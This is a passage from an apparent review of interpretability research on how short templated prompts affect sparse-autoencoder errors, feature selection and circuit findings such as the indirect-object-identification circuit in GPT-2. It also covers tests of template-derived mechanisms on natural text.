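| Model | Extreme tokens, standard | Extreme tokens, bypass | Ordinary tokens, standard | Ordinary tokens, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 247 | 106 | 576 | 565 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 159 | 61 | 385 | 382 |
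| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21,004 | 2,506 | 1,167 | 989 |

A standard SAE's error outside PC1 is smaller on extreme tokens than on ordinary ones in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but 18 times larger in Qwen. Because first tokens make up a large share of short prompts, these prompts should have a lower average error in GPT-2 and a higher one in Qwen, even if every token is normal for its position. With one extreme token in a 14-token prompt, the standard Qwen SAE's average error would be about 2,580, more than twice its average on ordinary tokens. An alarm based on this error would go off for almost any short prompt in Qwen and would not go off in GPT-2.

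The same figures suggest that bypass might reduce content error by about 4% in GPT-2 and 58% in Qwen on a 14-token templated prompt with one extreme token. Both estimates are calculated from natural text and assume that templated tokens behave like natural ones.

In some models, removing PC1 from the score discards little information beyond token position. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component with the average for its position and measured the model's loss. The loss hardly changed in GPT-2 (3.929 to 3.933), Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 carries more than positional information in that model. A study of templates in Qwen should therefore report the error along PC1 as well as the content FVU.

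### Features that exist to rebuild the first token

PC1 also affects which features researchers select for study, not just the overall error. An SAE can reconstruct a large value along PC1 with one feature that points in that direction, or with several features that point partly elsewhere and cancel out. Take two features,

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

where v is the PC1 direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Using each with strength a/(2 cos θ) gives exactly a·v, because the u parts cancel. The choice of u is arbitrary, so two training runs can arrive at entirely different pairs. If a researcher then sets one of the pair to zero, the cancellation fails and leaves an error of length (a/2)·tan θ along u. With a massive a, the damage is large even though the feature represents nothing about the text.

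Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the model's loss rose when they zeroed each one. They counted a feature as recurring if an SAE trained from a different random start had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 47% of all features. In a separate experiment with ten training runs, leaving the first position out of the loss raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 5.5% to 70%, without any retraining.

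A ranking made on short templates could have the same fault, since first tokens make up a large share of the data and later tokens attend to them. Bypass raised the recurrence of the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% in the models where PC1 had caused the problem. Excluding features aligned with PC1 from the ranking worked about as well, and researchers can do that with an existing SAE.

Delisle and Tan also tested the corrected rankings on templated prompts. They built sentences from ten patterns and edited five features to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject's number changed. To succeed, the same edit also had to leave the choice unchanged when only another noun changed. With features from the original ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. Excluding PC1-aligned features raised it to 9% in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B, while bypass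 raised it to 7% and 37.5%. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is weaker, the rate was 64% to 65% with every ranking. They ranked the features on Wikipedia text, so the experiment shows that outliers in natural text can spoil feature selection for a template task. It does not measure how well the SAEs reconstruct templates.

### What the remaining error contains

Even with bypass, these SAEs leave about 11% to 28% of the content variance unexplained, depending on the model. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found that much of an SAE's error is linearly predictable from the activation it was reconstructing. The SAE therefore consistently leaves out some of the same information. An analysis in terms of SAE features will miss this information, which matters only for templates that rely on it.

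The size of the error is also an unreliable guide to its effect on the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan compared standard SAEs with SAEs trained on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that the main directions have similar variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening made total FVU 2.4 times higher but lowered the loss from 2.505 to 2.465. Content FVU matched the change in loss better, falling from 0.32 to 0.20. In GPT-2, however, whitening lowered content FVU slightly but raised the loss from 4.114 to 4.136.

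Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs had roughly similar FVU, but replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction consistently raised the loss more. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries all the information passed from earlier layers to later ones, while a single layer's output is only a small part of it. To check whether reconstruction errors matter on a template, researchers can directly measure the change in the answer's logit difference.

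### Counting features

Researchers can count how many features an input activates instead of measuring error. An unfamiliar activation might take many features to describe, even if the SAE reconstructs it well. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with typos.

To ensure that typos were unfamiliar to the model, the researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain none. Each token was a single character, so typos didn't change how the text was divided into tokens. The researchers then changed one character in a varying share of the words, keeping the text's length the same, and counted the different SAE features active anywhere in the passage. The count at layer 6 rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30%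 higher than for clean text.

They repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The number of active features again rose with the share of typos, and the model's accuracy fell from 66.7% on clean questions to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos.

Suresh and colleagues describe the additional features as spurious. Some may instead represent the misspellings correctly, since a text with many odd letter sequences contains more to describe than a clean one. In the experiment that comes closest to testing whether the features cause the errors, the researchers trained Llama to bring its SAE features on faulty speech-recognition transcripts closer to the average for clean passages. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose by 8.9 percentage points on the transcripts, but also by 7.9 points on the clean text, so most of the gain was not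 specific to unfamiliar input.

They also combine the two signals in a single score,

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand gets a weight of 6.9, and one that fires on one in ten gets 2.2. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569. On passages with typos in 20% of the words, the score had almost no correlation with Mahalanobis distance (below 0.09 in absolute value), so the two methods identify different inputs as unfamiliar.

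This score depends directly on feature strengths, so a massive activation on the first token could dominate the average for a short templated prompt. The typo experiments avoid this problem because each corrupted passage is the same length as its clean version. If the score were used to compare 14-token prompts with long documents, it would partly measure length.

### Which feature count to use

Length affects some feature counts more than others. Suresh et al. count the distinct features over a whole passage. This count tends to grow with the passage, so a 14-token prompt will have a low count simply because it has few tokens. He et al. report the average number of active features per token, which does not grow automatically with length, although theirs rose by 10% on very long documents.

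The number of active features per token is useless as a signal in a TopK SAE. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 64, so the count hardly varies between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For this reason, Suresh et al. used only SAEs with a penalty on feature strength. He et al. trained TopK SAEs, then replaced the fixed number with a threshold so that the count could vary between tokens.

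A third possible count is the number of distinct features that activate across a whole dataset. This would probably be low for templated prompts, because thousands of sentences share the same few patterns and a short list of names. Dataset and per-prompt counts measure different kinds of atypicality, so the dataset could look simpler than natural text even if every prompt had a normal count.

There is little reason to expect templates to behave like text full of typos, since an IOI sentence has normal spelling, plain grammar and common words. The most relevant result in this section for such text comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who replaced Gemma's activations with SAE reconstructions on different parts of the Pile. The loss increased least on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated maths questions, and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings.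 They suggest that the maths text was easy because it is so formulaic, and that Europarl was hard because the SAEs were trained mostly on English.

If formulaic wording explains the maths result, SAEs might also do well on templates. But that result is about the effect on predictions rather than reconstruction error, and easily predicted text may leave less room for the loss to rise. None of these studies compares SAE error or feature counts on a standard templated dataset with those on natural text of the same length. Such a comparison would need to measure squared error and count active features separately at each position, using the same SAE and the same treatment of BOS for both sets.

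## Circuit experiments that change the template

Researchers can test whether a finding depends on its template by changing the template and checking whether the same components still produce the behavior. If they find a different circuit, there are at least three possible causes. The new prompts may have different activation statistics because of their length or the positions of their words. They may contain different cues, such as a second repeated name, that require a different computation. Or the model may work as before while the measurement changes, because ablation now replaces activations with averages from a different set of prompts. Only the first cause would mean that short templates put the model in an atypical state.

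### How the IOI circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues summarise the IOI circuit as a procedure with three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching copies a head's output from a second prompt, but only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from that head to the logits. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads act in this order:

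1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to "went". Both record where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass this record on. Their output changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
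4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The name-mover heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. They also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's early activation through one of these heads, the name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers take over if the main ones fail, so removing all three main name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

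The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the subject's name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts that reversed or randomised these signals, and found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31 p + 0.99 t.

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, while t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself. With only the position reversed, the measured logit difference was −0.99, so GPT-2 small gave "John" the higher logit.

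### The reference prompts behind the score

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by keeping the outputs of its 26 heads at the positions where they act and replacing every other head output with its average over their three-name reference prompts from the same pattern. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

This score depends on the reference prompts in two ways. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant in the pattern, so the circuit contains only what the model needs beyond that. The circuit also includes each head only at tokens with a particular role, such as duplicate-token heads at the second mention of the subject. To run the circuit on a new prompt, a researcher has to mark that mention, and the subject is always the wrong answer.

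Even on its own template, the circuit is incomplete. If it contained everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. A search for counterexamples found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show how much the faithfulness score depends on the replacement. They tested three kinds of replacement on Wang and colleagues' circuit and on circuits found by three automated search methods. Resampling takes activations from one three-name prompt with the same pattern and length. Learned constants are values trained to keep the output close to the full model's. The table gives faithfulness on a scale where 0 matches a fully ablated model and 1 matches the intact one.

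| Circuit | Averages | Resampling | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The model and prompts are the same throughout, so almost all of the variation within a row must come from the replacement. If a circuit scores 0.96 on one template and 0.64 on another, the difference may therefore come only from the baseline.

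### Prompts that repeat both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that the three-step procedure cannot solve. Their DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for the indirect object, Mary) insert a statement such as "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, so both names occur twice. The TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the correct name the most frequent. In both cases, discarding repeated names leaves no answer. The researchers ran both GPT-2 small and the circuit from Wang and colleagues on 200 prompts of each type. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

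| Measure | Base prompts | DoubleIO prompts | TripleIO prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, circuit alone | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 still scores the correct name higher than the incorrect one, but the gap shrinks each time the correct name is repeated. In the circuit meant to explain GPT-2's behavior, the gap hardly changes, so on TripleIO prompts it is more than two and a half times as large as GPT-2's.

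Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation and call the effect S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads then partly suppress both names. The circuit includes the repetition detectors only at the second "John", so ablation replaces their response to "Mary" with an average. "John" is then the only repeated name that reaches the S-inhibition heads, so they suppress it and the circuit outputs "Mary".

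The attention weights fit this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the ablated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 change in the same direction. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 still does fairly well on DoubleIO prompts. The base prompts could not have exposed S2 hacking, because they repeat only one name.

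The ablation baseline therefore explains the circuit's excess, but not the model's own drop. The new prompts are longer and also repeat another name. An earlier control by Wang and colleagues separates these two changes by adding a sentence that mentions either the recipient or the subject again, using the same patterns for both. Mentioning the recipient again reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts. Mentioning the subject again raised the logit difference slightly, to 3.64, with 0.4% wrong. Both sets have the same extra length, so the drop must come from the repeated name rather than from length or early position.

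### The heads and the algorithm

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search for each type. They found no heads to add to the original 26, but the circuit lacked the routes from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Including these routes added 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, so 92% and 85% of the new circuits' edges come from the original. The new circuits reproduce 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on base prompts. The edge overlap may be somewhat overstated, because a search that extends an existing circuit is better at finding missing edges than at identifying old ones that are no longer needed.

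One reading of these results is that the circuit generalises, since the same heads have the same functions on prompts that weren't used to find them. Another is that the stated algorithm fails, because it gives no answer for DoubleIO, and a version that suppressed the most frequent name would choose "John" for TripleIO. GPT-2 usually gets both right, so something else must determine which of the two repeated names it chooses. Nainani and colleagues found that the model does better when the correct name comes first, and that head 2.2, a previous-token head, responds mainly to whichever name comes first. Both readings can be true, because a correct account of what each head does need not explain how the model chooses an answer.

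*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides more evidence that the heads generalise. The researchers reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then studied prompts that list coloured objects and ask for the colour of one of them. Among the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two tasks shared 25 of 32. The heads that copy names in IOI copy colours here, but the S-inhibition heads send a noisy signal that doesn't help. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in IOI raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. The colour prompts are still templated, but they include a worked example and are several times as long as an IOI sentence, so the shared heads are not specific to the first 14 positions.

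A circuit that works for several templates can also be a mixture of separate circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining two tasks, arithmetic and questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions, and most of its edges belonged to one or both of the single-task circuits. A high average score over 15 IOI patterns therefore does not show that GPT-2 handles all of them in the same way.

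### Circuits for single prompts

One way around this problem is to find a separate circuit for each prompt and then see which circuits resemble each other. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this without ablation averages. They start from a head's attention score for a pair of tokens, which they split into a sum over separate directions:

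score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s).

Here x_d is the activation of the token that attends, x_s is the activation of the token it attends to, and the directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's weights. Earlier components can influence attention through each direction. The method removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed contributions as the cause of the attention, then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

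Franco and colleagues applied this to IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Name-mover head 9.9 was in both groups but received very different signals. When the subject came first, four heads marked the recipient as the second item in a pair. When the recipient came first, head 9.9 relied on more general signs of parallel structure. This interpretation is tentative because a language model wrote the signal descriptions, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had descriptions that tested as fitting better than chance. The grouping does not depend on the descriptions.

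In GPT-2, this grouping rules out ablation averages as the cause, because the method does not use any. Length and early position are also unlikely causes, because swapping the two opening names changes neither the prompt's length nor its first word. The swap does change the order of the names, and that cue remains the best explanation. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead formed smaller groups that followed the wording. Different wordings can change the length, punctuation and cues at once, so the Pythia result cannot separate the first two causes.

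*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also found circuits for single prompts, with 1,000 prompts per task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Circuits also differed by template for IOI and for a number-comparison task, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The method uses a second prompt as its baseline, so when the tested prompt is "The book on the table", the parts outside the circuit take their activations from "The books on the table". The baseline therefore changes with the template, and this study alone cannot rule out any of the three causes.

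The same paper explains why some single prompts have extremely poor scores. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's. If the model's change is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.3, faithfulness is 3. If the model's change is 0.6 and the circuit's is 0.8, the gap is the same but faithfulness is 1.33. A reasonable circuit can therefore score very poorly on a template where the full model's output changes little.

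Circuits also vary between samples of prompts from the same template, so overlap between templates needs a baseline for comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one task with Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 74.9% of the edges found in either circuit. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset shared 65% to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample would. When the researchers also renamed the labels in the prompt, the overlap in one setting was between 39% and 56%, depending on circuit size. The study doesn't separate cues from activation statistics, but it shows that some apparent effects of a template are ordinary sampling variation.

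*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* allows for such variation when it tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Its IOI versions differ, for example, in the number of people or in whether the sentence is active or passive. Circuits transferred in both directions in 3 of the 21 comparisons across three models, in one direction in 14, and in neither in 4. The differences between versions affect more than one of the possible causes at once.

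The same paper made a narrower comparison using lists of objects in boxes, changing only which object the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The prompts should be about the same length in both cases, so a general effect of short prompts probably doesn't explain the drop. However, the circuit's baseline also depends on the question, so the drop could still be an artefact of ablation.

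### Prompts the model gets wrong

A model may respond differently to words that a template uses interchangeably. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with eight possible objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on 19 of the other 255. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's next word was the recipient's name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. Some of the failures may be ordinary continuations, such as "the keys to the house", rather than choices of the wrong person.

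The researchers then looked for SAE features that were more active on the failures. The strongest had an automatic label about cryptographic keys and was almost inactive unless the prompt contained "the keys". Removing it did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simple classifier predicted failure equally well from the raw activations and from the top 100 features, scoring 0.93 with each, where 0.5 is chance. When they generated the prompts with five random seeds, including the original one, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first only in the original run.

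The features mostly identified a word in the prompt. They did not show that the activations were unusual for GPT-2, and the study did not measure SAE reconstruction error. But the behavioural result is informative because it shows that the object itself is the cue for the failures. Changing "a drink" to "the keys" leaves the pattern and the number of words unchanged, so length and early position cannot explain the failures. An ablation baseline cannot explain them either, since the researchers counted the failures in the intact model.

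Zhang and colleagues tested whether IOI circuits make the same mistakes as the model. When only the two names were compared, GPT-2 small chose the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the four circuits in the earlier table matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors and chose the correct name on the rest. As with S2 hacking, the circuit does better than the model, but here the prompts come from the standard template.

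Part of this gap comes from the choice of replacement activations. With resampling instead of mean ablation, the same circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, though its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Missing components account for more of the gap. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads whose outputs would recover the errors and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. The extension also improved agreement on both errors and correct answers under resampling, so its benefit is not specific to mean ablation.

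The original circuit lacked, among other things, information about the object. For the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information its added heads read from the object with the corresponding information for "snack". The extended circuit then gave the correct name in 107 cases. When they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the effect passes through those heads. The intervention did not change the names or the sentence pattern, which again suggests that the errors depend on a cue in the text rather than on the length of the prompt.

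### The prefix control

Most of these experiments change the words but leave the sentence at the start of the context. They can show that cues or baselines matter, but they don't show whether the same sentence would use a different circuit later in a text. An experiment on that question would run each sentence in three conditions:

- after a BOS token, with nothing else before it
- after a BOS token, with the position numbers it would have later in a text
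- after a BOS token and a natural passage that contains neither name

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of absolute position, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the preceding text, with position and BOS matched. The second condition is artificial because GPT-2 was never trained on inputs with a jump in position numbers. Researchers would also need several unrelated passages, because any single passage adds cues. They would need to compute separate ablation averages for each condition, from three-name prompts with the same prefix and position numbers, or the baseline would change along with the context.

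The same design could test why circuits differ between templates. If e_A and e_B are a head's effects on the logit difference in templates A and B, the test would compare e_A − e_B with and without the passage. With the passage present, e_A − e_B should shrink if it comes from the unusual statistics of short prompts, but stay about the same if it comes from the wording of the templates.

No published study appears to have run this control in full, but two experiments cover parts of it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) altered a subject–verb agreement template in six ways to test whether its circuit depended on the absolute positions of subject and verb. The circuit's score for controlling the verb was 83% on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most altered ones. The exception was a version with an adverb just before the verb. Small shifts in position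 therefore seem to matter less than what comes directly before the prediction, although the altered sentences were still short.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from prompts with longer prefixes and patched them into the original prompts, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after. The S-inhibition heads use information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, so those heads must also have produced a usable signal in the longer prompts. This is good evidence that the signal does not depend on absolute position, at least over the prefix lengths tested. But the model still ran the name-mover heads and made its final prediction in the original short context, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the activations themselves or repeat the circuit search with a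 natural passage before the prompt.

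## Tests of template-derived findings on natural text

Some researchers have taken a mechanism they found on artificial prompts and tested it on ordinary text. A successful test can support claims of different strength:

- **The component still matters.** Removing it from the model does more damage on natural text than removing comparable components.
- **It does the same job.** It responds to the same information as on the templates, and affects the output in the same way.
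- **It explains most of the behaviour.** It accounts for most of what the model does whenever the behaviour occurs in natural text.

An attention head with several functions can matter on natural text while performing a different function from the one it performed on the template. It can also perform the same function while other components handle most natural cases.

### Induction heads on web text

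Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested induction heads in OLMoE, an open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The artificial prompts were 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair of tokens, A B, and ended with a second A, so a model that copies should predict B. Xu selected the four heads whose attention from the last A to B was at least 50 times the baseline for other positions.

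On the artificial prompts, OLMoE predicted B only 4.8% of the time, and zeroing the four heads reduced this to zero. Zeroing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%, so the selected heads had only 1.4 times the effect of the random ones. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in those layers that contribute to induction.

The contrast was larger on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Xu looked only at positions where the correct next token had already occurred in the context. Zeroing the four heads affected accuracy at these positions 7.5 times as much as zeroing random heads did, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. This is good evidence that the heads still matter on real text, but it doesn't establish Xu's conclusion that they are the circuit doing induction there.

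Xu reports only the ratios, which don't show how much accuracy fell. A ratio of 7.5 could mean a drop of 15 percentage points compared with 2 for the random control, or 0.15 points compared with 0.02. The ratio also depends on which random heads serve as the control. In a separate check on the artificial prompts, with a larger set of heads, Xu drew eight more random controls for OLMoE. Accuracy after zeroing them ranged from 3.85% to 15.6%, and some of these ablations tripled the original accuracy.

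Also, many of the selected positions do not require induction, because a word such as "the" will have occurred earlier in almost any long passage, often after a different word. Comparing positions where the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier with positions where only the next token had occurred would show whether the heads perform the same function on web text.

Some heads act as both induction heads and sink heads. Xu found one in Pythia-410M that attended most strongly to the first token, at 287 times the baseline, but also to the induction target, at 124 times. Removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on the artificial prompts. If removing it also made predictions on web text worse, the loss of either role could be the cause.

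The artificial sequences were 256 tokens long, so the OLMoE result provides little evidence about mechanisms found on 14-token prompts. It does show that a finding from highly improbable text can be relevant to ordinary text.

### Heads that serve mainly the template

Xu's smallest model has 51 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, with a templated memory test in about a tenth of the examples. In the test, "The secret code is" is followed by a codeword, which the model must later recall. Xu identified four heads in the first layer that retrieve the codeword, then measured the model's accuracy on the test and its ordinary validation loss.

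| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on the code test | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| The four retrieval heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four control heads in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| A random set in the same layer | 83.1% | 1.754 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The retrieval heads are essential for the code test, but removing them raises the ordinary loss by 0.117, only slightly more than the 0.096 from removing the control heads. The increase is about 2.4 times that from removing the random set. The retrieval heads therefore only narrowly meet the weakest standard, that the component still matters.

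The ordinary loss averages over all tokens, and few tokens in a simple story require the model to retrieve a word from far back. An effect limited to those tokens would almost vanish in the average. The web-text test with OLMoE avoided this dilution by selecting positions in advance, so its result applies only to those positions. The small model had also trained on the exact template, which favored developing heads for that template. Training on ordinary web text does not comparably favor heads that serve only IOI sentences.

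### Subject–verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes a more demanding test. It uses prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", after which Pythia-1B should prefer "is" to "are". The paper's circuit consists of one attention head and 18 feed-forward neurons. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries this information to the last token, and eight neurons there help turn it into a preference for one verb form.

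They measured the preference by the average logit difference, or gap, between the original sentence's correct verb form and the other form. They then copied the circuit's activations from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number. If G_b is the original gap, G_s the gap when the model reads the matching sentence, and G_p the gap after copying, the circuit's sufficiency is

(G_b − G_p) / (G_b − G_s).

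The score is 100% if copying the activations shifts the preference as much as changing the subject does. They also measured necessity, the share of the gap that disappears when the circuit is mean-ablated.

| Text | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template: "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
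| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText sentences | 73% | 82% |

The researchers took 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a version of each with the subject switched between singular and plural. They also changed past-tense verbs to the present tense. They computed the averages for the necessity score on these same sentences, so the baseline matched the text being tested.

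The copied activations changed the verb in the expected direction, which is stronger evidence than an ablation score alone. The circuit therefore had the same function in the Wikipedia sentences and accounted for most of the agreement behaviour there.

But these sentences closely resemble the template. All 80 begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, as in "The walls of the nave", and most continue with a preposition. The researchers ran them without the preceding article text, so the subject is the second word in both datasets. The test therefore cannot show whether the circuit works when the subject comes after several hundred tokens.

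### Where the agreement circuit fails

The sample did not reveal that an adverb in the template weakened the circuit's effect. When the researchers changed the template to "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. Copying the circuit's activations reduced the model's preference for the original verb form from 3.70 to 0.56 but did not reverse it. On the unchanged template, copying had reversed the preference, from 3.48 to −2.30.

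The adverb did not hurt the model's performance, since the original gap was slightly larger than on the unchanged template. Other components must therefore carry much of the agreement signal in these sentences. None of the 80 Wikipedia openings has an adverb just before the verb, so their average of 82% does not cover this case.

How well the circuit explains agreement in general depends on how often an adverb comes before the verb. If the circuit scored 42% on sentences with this word order and 82% on the rest, its average would be about 78% if a tenth of natural sentences had that order, and 62% if half did. Both proportions are invented, but a claim to explain most of a behaviour in natural text needs an estimate of the real proportion.

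Results from the shortest template suggest a weakness in the same part of the circuit. Activations copied from "The guard that liked the doctor" into the original template gave a sufficiency of 97%, but activations from sentences like "The guard" gave only 59%. Because of the causal mask, "guard" has the same activation after "The" in both sources. The difference must therefore arise at the last token, where the head writes its output and the final neurons respond. In the shortest template, the last token is also the subject. This part of the circuit seems to depend on which token comes just before the verb.

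The researchers also report losses for the correct verb, which allow a rare direct comparison between templated and natural text. The average loss was 4.05 on the template and 2.08 on the Wikipedia sentences, so the typical probability of the correct verb was about 1.7% and 12.5%. The verb was far less predictable on the template, but two ablations had almost the same effect on both datasets, which shows that a difference in predictability does not always mean that different components matter. Replacing the first layer's feed-forward output at the subject with an average raised the loss by 0.82 on the template and 0.83 on the Wikipedia sentences. Doing the same at layer 5 changed each loss by at most 0.01.

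### Checking the mechanism on each input

An average score does not show which individual inputs the model processes with a given mechanism. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed a check for single prompts. They start with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For example, to decide whether an item costs between two given prices, the model might compare its price with each limit and then combine the results. The researchers then search for the part of the activation that represents such an intermediate result, V.

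For a new prompt, they copy its V into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, leaving the rest of each activation, B, unchanged. They average the probability of the new prompt's answer over these runs:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B).

A high average means that V is enough to produce the answer regardless of the prompt's other details, as the proposed account predicts, while a low average suggests that the model reached its answer another way.

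Huang and colleagues used this score to predict whether the model's answers were correct, on five tasks that included IOI. They also tested altered prompts, for example with names from another language or with a lira sign in place of a dollar sign. On altered prompts, the method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

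The mechanism therefore remained informative when details of the prompt changed. The altered prompts still had known slots, however, so the result does not extend to natural text. On a web page, researchers would first need to locate the relevant name or price. If they could do this reliably, they could use the method to test whether a component does the same job in each sentence.

### Retrieval heads learned from real and artificial data

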